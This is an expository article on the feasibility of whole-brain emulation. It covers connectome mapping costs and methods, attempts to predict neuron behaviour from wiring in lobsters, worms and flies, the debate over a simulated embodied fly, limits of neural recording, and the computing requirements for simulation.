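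Tracing by hand took about 11 hours per neuron in early work on the fly. Neural networks now do most of the tracing. The male fly project used flood-filling networks, which start from a point inside a neuron and spread outwards through neighbouring voxels until they reach the cell's edge. They can stop too early, which splits one neuron into pieces, or leak through a blurred membrane and merge two neurons into one.

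Long axons make these errors much more damaging. Suppose that errors occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per millimetre. The chance that software traces an axon of length *L* with no errors is then

P = e^(−rL)

Software that makes one error every 10 millimetres on average would correctly trace 90% of one-millimetre axons, but fewer than one in 20,000 axons that are 100 millimetres long. Software that is good enough for a fly can therefore fail on nearly every long-range neuron in a mammal.

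People correct the errors, and the time this takes per neuron varies greatly between species. Proofreaders spent about 44 person-years on the male fly's nervous system, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. Correcting just the local part of the axon of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours. This costs around $400 if the proofreaders earn $10 an hour, and laboratories that hire a commercial service may pay $500 to $1,000.

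If all 70 million of a mouse's neurons were as hard to proofread as that, the job would take 2.8 billion hours and cost $28 billion. Many neurons are simpler, so this is probably too high. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing an alternative to manual proofreading, adapted a lower estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion from a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a Wellcome report for a figure of "upwards of $1 billion", so all of these estimates are rough.

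Better software is quickly reducing the work. On a recent sample of mouse hippocampus, proofreaders corrected the axons of one cell type five times as efficiently as before, which would bring the cost of a cortical pyramidal cell down to about $80. PATHFINDER, which Januszewski and colleagues released in 2025, proposes many ways of joining neuron fragments, and then a second network, which looks at a larger region, scores how much each result resembles a real neuron. On high-quality images from a multi-beam microscope, it let a proofreader check 84 times as much tracing. The same gain would cut the cost of the $400 neuron to about $5 and the time to about half an hour, as in the fly. Other tissue and other microscopes may not produce images as clean, and missing sections would still need human attention, but each human correction is also training data for the next version of the software.

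### Finding the synapses

In the male fly, software detected 46 million sites that send signals and 312 million that receive them, since one sending site in a fly usually faces several receivers. Berg and colleagues checked samples and found that about 82% of the detections were real, and that the software had found about 81% of the actual synapses.

A connection is useful only if the map identifies the neurons at both ends. Proofreaders examined every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections and matched 98.9% of the neurons' nuclei to a proofread cell. But only 40.1% of the connections, or about 125 million, have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the rest presumably end on small twigs that proofreaders have not attached to a neuron.

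Missed synapses are less of a problem for a general map of the fly than for a copy of an individual brain. Strong connections consist of many synapses, so they still show up when the software misses a fifth of them, and neurons of the same type tend to connect in the same pattern. But if a memory depended on a few weak connections that the map had missed, they could not be inferred from other neurons.

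### What researchers have mapped

The table lists the main maps made with electron microscopes. The synapse counts are not strictly comparable, because the two adult fly counts include only synapses with a proofread neuron at both ends.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses | Complete, with about ten datasets from both sexes and several ages |
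| Fly, adult female brain | 139,255 | about 54.5 million | Complete and proofread |
| Fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | about 125 million | Complete and proofread |
| Zebrafish larva, whole brain | roughly 100,000 | no final count | Imaged several times, proofreading in progress |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | about 150 million | 104 neurons fully proofread |

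The human synapse count comes from Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues, who published the human sample in 2024, and most of the other figures for vertebrates come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain. The human sample also has far fewer neurons per cubic millimetre, so there is much more tissue to image for each neuron.

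John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first map of a worm's wiring in 1986. It filled 340 pages. They traced every neuron by hand and combined data from parts of several worms. Almost 40 years passed before anyone completed a map of an adult fly's brain. That project used 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

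The male fly map was the first to join a fly's brain to its nerve cord through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. It also shows that much of the wiring is standard. Berg and colleagues sorted the neurons into 11,691 types and matched 97.5% of them to a type in earlier maps of other flies. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure the behavior of each neuron type once and apply the result to every brain. Sex accounts for some of the remaining differences. In *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ in form between the sexes. Because these neurons make so many connections, 12% of the male brain's neurons show differences in wiring.

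### What a mouse or human map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the worm and about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish work, including every step from preparing the tissue to proofreading. At those rates, mapping the worm cost about $5 million in today's money, and mapping a larval zebrafish would cost about $10 million, though it has more than 300 times as many neurons.

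Multiplying by the number of neurons gives a rough price for larger brains.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The survey's short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a budget of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. These budgets allow about $14 per mouse neuron and little more than $1 per human neuron. The companion's chart shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030. The cost took almost 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, it would have to halve every nine months.

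A fixed price per neuron also doesn't account for how the amount of tissue per neuron varies between species. The male fly's nervous system has about 490 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron. A mouse brain has about 14 times as much and a human brain about 28 times as much. Imaging costs depend on volume, so a method that maps small animals for $100 a neuron would cost more per neuron in a mouse.

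Cheaper proofreading would not be enough by itself. The estimate that E11 Bio adapted includes $300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $800 million for aligning the images and running the tracing software. Even with free proofreading, mapping a mouse brain would cost $1.1 billion, or about $16 a neuron. Scaling by volume gives about $2.6 trillion for a human brain. E11 Bio attributes more than 95% of the cost of a mouse map to proofreading, but its own figures support that only at the top of its cost range, and the share is about 86% at the bottom.

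The $300 million imaging estimate may also be low. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run, so running twenty for four years would cost between $700 million and $3.5 billion. A dedicated facility could probably run them more cheaply than today's laboratories do, and the $300 million estimate seems to be based on those lower costs.

### Storing the images

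At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. A mouse brain has about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, which take up 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte, at two bytes each. Images of a human brain of 1.0 to 1.4 litres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025, so uncompressed images of one human brain would fill at least an eighth of it.

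Compression makes the volume of data manageable. Methods based on neural networks have already shrunk electron microscope images by a factor of 128 without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. The same compression would reduce the data for a mouse brain to about 8 petabytes, which a small data centre could hold, and the data for a human brain to about 16 to 22 exabytes.

Moving the data is also feasible. To image a human brain in a year, the microscopes would have to send out about 600 terabits a second, or about 5 with compression. Google's data centres have carried 13,000 terabits a second internally. Labelling molecules would add more data, since each new colour requires another set of images. A human brain imaged in 30 colours would produce about 72 zettabytes uncompressed and a little over half a zettabyte compressed.

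Compressed images still have to be searched and analysed, and software that works on a cubic millimetre may not work on a whole brain. But storage and networks are improving for reasons unrelated to neuroscience, so handling the data looks like the least worrying part of the pipeline.

### Expansion microscopy

Ordinary light microscopes are cheap and can show chosen proteins in different colours, but they blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak a slice in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They then soften the tissue and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly and pull the tissue's molecules apart. Common protocols enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times, and repeating the process can enlarge it more than 40 times. At about 24 times, an ordinary confocal microscope can show features about 15 nanometres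 wide.

LICONN, a method that Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, uses this to trace every neuron in a small volume of mouse brain. Its resolution is about 20 nanometres across the slice and 50 nanometres in depth, and the tracing is about as accurate as in electron microscope projects. The same images can show labels for proteins on both sides of a synapse, and for some gap junctions, which are hard to find with an electron microscope. Tavakoli and colleagues also trained a network to predict, from the tissue's shape alone, where some of the synaptic proteins are, which could reduce the number of labels a large project needs.

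LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a mouse brain would take one light microscope about 370 years, compared with about 80 years for a multi-beam electron microscope. The gap would be wider at equal detail, because LICONN's voxels are more than twice as large. But the light microscopes are far cheaper, so a laboratory could buy many of them. Other teams have imaged whole expanded mouse brains much faster at lower resolution. Nobody has yet combined that speed with LICONN's resolution, and large pieces of gel tend to distort.

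### Protein barcodes

An axon is hard to trace because it looks like its neighbours. If each neuron carried its own label, software could match its fragments on opposite sides of a damaged section without following the fibre between them. Brainbow, a method from 2007, did a simple version of this by making mouse neurons produce random mixtures of coloured proteins, which gave about 100 distinguishable shades.

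E11 Bio's method, PRISM, has many more combinations. Researchers inject a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one small protein tag. Each neuron picks up a random subset of the viruses and makes the corresponding tags. The researchers then expand the tissue and stain it in several rounds to read each neuron's combination of tags, or barcode. In a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, report that the barcodes made tracing more accurate for the neurons that carried them.

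With 25 tags, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵ or about 34 million possible barcodes. In a human brain, more than 2,000 neurons would share each code. This causes confusion mainly where two neurons with the same code meet. A neuron with 4,000 partners has about a one in 8,000 chance that one of them has its code, so about 10 million of the brain's neurons would have a partner with the same code. Zanichelli and colleagues reach the same total and consider it better than the current error rates of electron microscope maps, especially since a neuron's position would often distinguish it from others with its code.

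The viruses are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The best current ones reach only 5 to 20% of the cells in the brain when injected into the blood. The tags also spread unevenly, so the far end of an axon may show a different barcode from the cell body. Only living neurons can make the tags, so copying a person's brain would require delivering the viruses throughout it before death. The method wouldn't work on brains already in storage.

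### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so microscopists could cut a brain into far fewer pieces and lose less tissue at the cuts. X-ray imaging also leaves the sample intact, so an electron microscope can re-examine it afterwards. In 2023 Carles Bosch and colleagues resolved individual synapses with an X-ray method called ptychography, which reconstructs an image from the way the tissue scatters the beam.

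Mapping a brain's wiring with X-rays requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Researchers already compete for time on the few that exist. Strong X-rays damage tissue, which limits how much detail they can reveal, and X-ray ptychography is still much too slow for a whole brain. The international SYNAPSE consortium plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show the thinnest axons.

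### What a wiring map omits

Electron microscope images show little of a cell's chemistry, including its receptors and ion channels. Gap junctions are about 2 nanometres wide, which is smaller than the voxels. Researchers can infer some of the missing information from the images. Berg and colleagues used software to predict each fly neuron's neurotransmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and a synapse's size gives some indication of its strength. Expansion microscopy can show proteins directly, but researchers have labelled only about 20 kinds in one piece of expanded tissue.

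A map also records a single moment in a brain that keeps rewiring itself, and one map can't show which features are unique to that individual. Worms and flies are the only adult animals with several complete maps to compare, and nobody has measured how much wiring differs from one mouse to another. Modellers who want to predict activity from a map have to get the missing information elsewhere.

### The remaining obstacles

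Two American projects are each trying to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the largest finished volume. Both belong to BRAIN CONNECTS, a ten-year programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A Harvard-led team is working on the hippocampal formation from 2023 to 2028. The NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* abstract describes this project as a test of a pipeline that could scale to the whole mouse brain, which is 50 times larger than the volume being mapped. The project's images may exceed tens of petabytes, and according to the abstract, staining, imaging, image processing and analysis all still need advances. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes the other project, which uses a different kind of electron microscope. Januszewski and Jain also mention work at Google on fish and mice.

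Funding has been less reliable than the technology. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that the US government's cuts to Harvard had taken away grants that teams at several institutions relied on. Harvard offered to cover up to 80% of its researchers' lost grants until June 2026. The NIH has since reissued a BRAIN CONNECTS call for technologies that could map whole brains, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. Some of the most experienced researchers are also moving to other work. Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged the female fly brain, is spending $19 million to give other biologists access to the microscopes rather than pursuing another giant connectome.

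A much larger budget would remove most of the obstacle to mapping a mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* quotes the Wellcome report's projection of about $10 billion and 15 years, and almost all of the money would pay for more microscopes, computing and proofreaders of the kinds that exist now. Because fixed tissue doesn't move or die, laboratories can divide a brain among as many machines as they can afford and work on it for years, which researchers who record from living brains can't do.

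A human brain is too big for that approach. At 40 hours each, its neurons would require about 1.7 billion person-years of proofreading, and imaging them would take 19,000 of the best microscopes a decade. In The New York Times (2025), Forrest Collman, who worked on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, said that the human brain "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible". Mapping one would require tracing software that hardly ever needs correction, much cheaper imaging, and a way to fix and stain a whole human brain evenly.

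These are mostly engineering problems. Engineers can tell whether a new method brings them closer by comparing its error rate or price per voxel with what they need. The main scientific risk is that the images will lack something a faithful copy needs. Even a perfect wiring map would then have to be made again with more labels.

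## Predicting how neurons behave from a map

The structure-to-function problem is to work out, from a scan of dead tissue, what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Simulations of a small circuit in the lobster's nervous system suggest that one wiring diagram can produce a great many kinds of activity. If each diagram could produce only one, the problem would be fairly easy.

### One wiring diagram, many behaviours

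The pyloric circuit controls muscles in a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in three bursts, always in the same order, and repeat the cycle about every 1.5 seconds. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) models the circuit as three neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, ranging from no effect to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. Each neuron had five or six versions, with different amounts of each type of ion channel. Trying every combination took 20,250,000 simulations (5⁶ × 6⁴).

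Changing the neurons while keeping the synapses the same could change the rhythm completely. Among five circuits with identical synapses, one fired its bursts in the right order and another reversed the order of two bursts. In a third, one neuron fired constantly while the other two stayed silent. Changing the synapses while keeping the neurons the same produced similarly varied results.

Working backwards from the rhythm to the settings is just as hard. Prinz and colleagues compared the simulations with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. They found 452,516 versions of the circuit that fell within the normal range on all 15 measures. Two of these versions had nearly the same rhythm, even though the strengths the team compared differed at least threefold between them. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range. The seventh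 had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich asked whether a database of models can adequately show how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues also noted that a real circuit must keep working when neuromodulators change its neurons, which might rule out many of the 452,516 models. But a modeller with only the wiring diagram and a recording of the normal rhythm would still have many candidates to choose from.

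A later study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, suggests that mistakes about a neuron's ion channels do more harm than mistakes about its synapses. This makes it harder to predict a neuron's behavior from a map, because electron microscopes show very little about ion channels.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

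Biologists have known the wiring of *C. elegans* since 1986, but still can't predict most of what the worm's neurons do. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how much the wiring explains. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Using a laser, they excited one neuron at a time for up to half a second, waited 30 seconds, and watched how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

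Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs joined by a direct synapse reliably showed no response. Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment with the wiring map. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used gene activity to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The simulation included signals that travelled through intermediate neurons. Its predictions had an R² below zero, meaning they were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response. The fit was still poor after software chose the best-fitting strength and sign for every connection on the map.

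Part of the mismatch came from signals that don't travel through the wiring. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. The map predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but exciting it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the map predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only by such chemical signals, which sometimes acted in less than a second.

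The experiment had its own problems. The worms were held still under the microscope, and the added genes made them so sluggish that they crawled at about an eighth of normal speed even when free. The simulation may also have done badly because of its assumptions about timing.

Later work from the same laboratory found the map more useful for prediction. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the stimulation data, allowing signals to travel only along known connections. The model predicted the responses the team had held back, including many between neurons with no direct synapse. A model with scrambled wiring did poorly. Andrew Leifer, who runs the laboratory, concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires", though Creamer added that chemical signalling could matter a lot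 for particular pairs of neurons.

The wiring therefore contains much of the information, but the modellers needed measurements from living worms to extract it. Nobody can stimulate the neurons of a preserved brain, so a modeller would have to assume that measurements from other individuals apply to it. The worm measurements were averages over many genetically identical animals.

Models of the whole worm are less advanced. OpenWorm, a project from the 2010s, combined the wiring with models of ion channels and a simulated body, and the newer BAAIWorm lets the simulated body's movements affect what the brain senses. Schons describes their behaviour as limited in range and often inaccurate. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models only a core group of neurons that control crawling. With no stimulation, the model's forward-crawling neurons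 settled at higher activity than its reversing neurons, which biased it towards moving forwards.

*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) instead predicted the worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Each experiment had captured only some of the neurons, which made it hard to fit a model of all of them, so its model treats neurons as independent of each other once the worm's behaviour is known. That is a reasonable way to decode movement, but it leaves out how one neuron affects another, which an emulation has to reproduce.

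### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Models of the fly have made more successful predictions than models of the worm, even though the fly has about 450 times as many neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a point neuron model of 127,400 neurons in an adult fly's brain, using the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and software predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

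Each neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. Its voltage returns to rest in about 20 milliseconds, and input from other neurons fades in about 5. Whenever a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it contacts goes up or down by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. The team adjusted only that number and took the other electrical values from earlier work.

The model treats all neurons as identical apart from their connections. It ignores their shapes, their internal states and the neurons that signal without spikes. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect it to get firing rates right, so they mostly tested yes-or-no predictions about two circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae.

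When the researchers activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the feeding tube moved.

| | Tube moved | Tube did not move |
|---|---|---|
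| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 92 of them. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did move the tube, with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy across all 164 predictions they could check. Without the 106 types, accuracy falls to 84%.

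Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e made food more attractive, but the model predicted that they would discourage feeding, and experiments with living flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would not strongly activate a grooming neuron, even though 78 synapses connect them to it.

The mistakes mostly follow from what the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting others has no activity to suppress. The model therefore missed a neuron type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by silencing a neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. It also missed Usnea, a type that flies need for normal feeding. Usnea neurons probably signal with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When Shiu and colleagues reduced these neurons' expression of a gene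 needed to make neuropeptides, the effect resembled silencing the neurons.

### A visual system trained to see motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) made more detailed predictions by also using the circuit's function. Its model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with about 1.5 million connections. The model repeats one wiring pattern across the visual field and assumes that all neurons of a type behave alike, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. These set how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

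Lappalainen and colleagues trained the models to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons, then compared the models' neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types already known to respond mainly to light getting either brighter or darker. They also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that detect the direction of motion.

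The models needed both the training and the wiring. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, they still predicted the response to brightness well but the response to direction poorly. Models built only from which cell types connect, without the wiring of individual neurons, did badly even after training.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model with the same wiring on the same task. T4c neurons detect upward motion in real flies, but in the model they preferred upward motion in some versions, downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The versions that got the direction backwards had an average task error only 0.4% higher than the correct ones. They had also swapped the roles of two types of neuron that feed into T4c. Measuring only the direction that T4c prefers would be enough to rule out the wrong versions and to get those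 two types right as well.

So the ambiguity that Prinz and colleagues found in three neurons also occurs in a large circuit with real wiring, but a few well-chosen recordings may remove much of it. Sparse wiring probably helps too. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated artificial networks and tried to recover their activity from the wiring alone. The median correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when the neurons had 10% of all possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 at every density.

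Applying the method to a whole brain requires knowing what every part does. In an article from the McGovern Institute, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete says this is the challenge, because nobody knows what most circuits do or how they do it. The method also gives every neuron of a type the same properties, so it can't reproduce anything a particular fly learnt through changes to individual synapses.

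Models of larval zebrafish are at an earlier stage. simZFish combines a simple neural network with a virtual visual system and body, and reproduces the way a fish swims along with a moving scene. Its makers also built a robot that does this in water. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the partial wiring map have accurately predicted activity in the circuit that holds a fish's eyes in position. For mouse models, researchers have to guess most of the wiring. The best known simulates about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

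### The embodied fly

*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, March 2026) announced that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had used a fly's connectome to control a simulated body. The announcement credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy", which matches the share of correct predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024. Those predictions were mostly about how particular neurons affect feeding and grooming, and they came from a model with no body, so the figure doesn't measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

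Two days later the company published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). The project joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and starts to eat. The software passes information between brain and body every 15 milliseconds.

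Eon's engineers built the links between brain and body by hand. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, but the software reads only a few. Two types make the body turn, one sets its forward speed, and one starts grooming. The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. The engineers chose how much each of these neurons affects the body and how strongly each sensation affects the brain.

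The brain model sends commands to a separate controller, which was trained to imitate how real flies walk and moves the leg joints. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The visual model was running, but the company called its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

The simulated fly also can't learn, because its synapses never change. The simulation largely leaves out hunger, arousal and hormones, which strongly affect how a real fly responds to food.

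Critics doubted that the wiring produced much of what viewers saw. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues connected a simulation of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. They used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the creature learnt to walk like a fly even though it had a worm's brain.

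Srinivas Turaga, one of the neuroscientists behind the visual model, said that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might also produce a walking fly. He added that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was better than a random one, because the company hadn't published enough detail. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 fly study and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

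Brunton's creature learnt its links between brain and body, whereas Eon says it chose its own by hand. But in both cases a trained network works out the leg movements, so we can learn almost nothing about the brain from realistic walking. The wiring may still matter for turning, stopping and feeding. Eon could test this by shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, and checking whether the virtual fly still reaches its food.

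The connectome that Eon used stops at the neck, and a better map would replace some of the handmade links. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a newer map, published in June 2026, which also shows how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes an attempt to get behaviour from the joined brain and nerve cord without training the network.

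### Why recordings are not enough

Recording a brain's activity would not fill in everything the map leaves out, because many different circuits can produce the same activity. Recordings also leave cause and effect unclear. If two neurons always fire together, the first may drive the second, or a third neuron may drive both.

Exciting one neuron and watching the others shows the direction of influence between them. It can also distinguish circuits whose ordinary activity looks identical. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic circuit, which shifts its timing by an amount that reveals how strongly its neurons are connected.

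Doing this once for every neuron in a fly's brain would take about 48 days at the worm laboratory's pace of one neuron every 30 seconds. A mouse's brain would take 67 years and a human's about 82,000 years, even with an instrument that could excite any neuron and watch all the others.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring map to choose which neurons to stimulate in order to measure the effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Its analysis suggests that small groups of fly neurons act almost independently of one another. If so, experimenters could test many groups at once. Nobody knows yet whether a mammal's brain is divided up in the same way.

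Exciting neurons one at a time also misses some effects. A neuron that fires only when two inputs arrive together would seem to respond to neither. Randi and colleagues therefore want to stimulate several neurons at once, which greatly increases the number of possible experiments.

### The limits of recording

Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Larval zebrafish and worms come closest. Schons estimates that the best recordings at single-cell resolution cover only 2% of the neurons in a mouse, 1% in an adult fly and almost none in a human. Even these recordings are usually too slow or too short.

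Every method of recording neurons has limits. Calcium imaging, which Randi and colleagues used, can follow up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it usually takes between 1 and 30 readings a second. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so several can merge into one reading. Thin probes covered in electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from the few thousand neurons near the probe. Voltage imaging uses molecules that glow according to a cell's voltage, and may eventually combine the advantages of both. In larval zebrafish it has recorded tens of thousands of neurons at nearly the speed of spikes, though only for short periods. Imaging with a microscope also usually requires holding the animal's head still, which prevents much of its normal behaviour.

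Better sensors and cameras could probably solve most of this in small transparent animals. Mammals are harder because their tissue scatters light, and electrodes displace some of the tissue they are meant to record. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data neuroscientists can record from a brain each second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But even the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life, so they miss most of what it learns.

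A model of a human brain will therefore probably depend on rules learnt from animals, and researchers would need a way to check that those rules hold in people.

### Digital twins

Some projects avoid the structure-to-function problem by fitting a model directly to recordings of living people's brain activity. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced one of the largest, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project will collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and use them to train an AI model. The scans are functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford hasn't said how much they are giving.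 The article also raises doubts about whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful.

Neither kind of scan can pick out individual neurons. A scanner that measures volumes of about a cubic millimetre adds together the effects of thousands of neurons. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a model trained on such data is a simulation. It might predict very well which regions of someone's brain will respond to a film, but it would contain no synapses, so it couldn't hold the person's memories the way the brain does.

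The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues that defines a digital twin more strictly, as a model of one particular person's brain that takes in new measurements as the brain changes. Eon's fly, which Shiu suggested is a digital twin, doesn't meet this definition because the fly that supplied the wiring is dead and the model never updates.

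The review also proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which ranks a model by how finely and completely researchers can measure the living brain, and how often they can update those measurements, instead of by the model's number of neurons. This is useful because some announced simulations contain billions of neurons, most of whose properties nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types, and MRI of the whole brain in one model. It would have the general wiring of a human brain and the large-scale activity of one person, but not that person's synapses.

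A twin is also easier to keep accurate than an upload, because new scans can correct its mistakes before they build up, as long as its original is alive. An upload of a preserved brain would get no such corrections, so the rules in the model would have to be right from the start.

### What would count as a solution

Zanichelli and colleagues want a standard set of tests for emulations, covering ordinary activity, responses to controlled stimulation and behaviour in a body. To test whether a brain's structure is enough to predict its function, the people building the model should see only the scan.

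This could be a blind version of Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to train an animal before scanning it. Larval zebrafish would be good subjects, because they can learn and much of their brain is visible under a microscope. One team would teach some of the fish a simple association and leave the others untrained. The team would record as much of each brain as possible, excite and silence chosen neurons, then preserve and scan the fish. A second team would receive only the scans. Using rules learnt from other fish, it would build a model of each fish and predict how its neurons responded to each intervention. It would also identify which fish had been trained and what they had learnt. The first team would reveal its recordings only after the second team had submitted its answers.

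To pass, the models would need errors no larger than a fish's own variation between trials, and they would have to predict better than both a model with shuffled wiring and a model of the average fish. Doing better than the shuffled model would show that the map matters, as it did in the fly. The average-fish model would be harder to outperform, but doing so is more important for uploading because it would mean that the scan had captured something about the individual.

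The ZAPBench recordings may come close to providing suitable data, because researchers are now reconstructing the same fish's wiring. However, the recordings are too slow to show single spikes.

The second team would then have to pass again with mouse cortex. Nobody can record a whole mouse brain, so the team would only need to predict the activity of the neurons the first team recorded, provided the first team chose them at random and kept the choice secret until the predictions were in.

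## Computing power needed at each level of detail

Even a team that could read every neuron's behaviour from a scan would need a computer able to simulate the brain. The computer has to do enough arithmetic each second to keep up with the brain and hold the brain's whole state in memory. Engineers measure arithmetic speed in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A petaflop machine does 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an exaflop machine does 10¹⁸.

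### Counting the operations

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the load at each level of detail by multiplying three numbers:

FLOPS = items to update × operations per item at each step × steps per second

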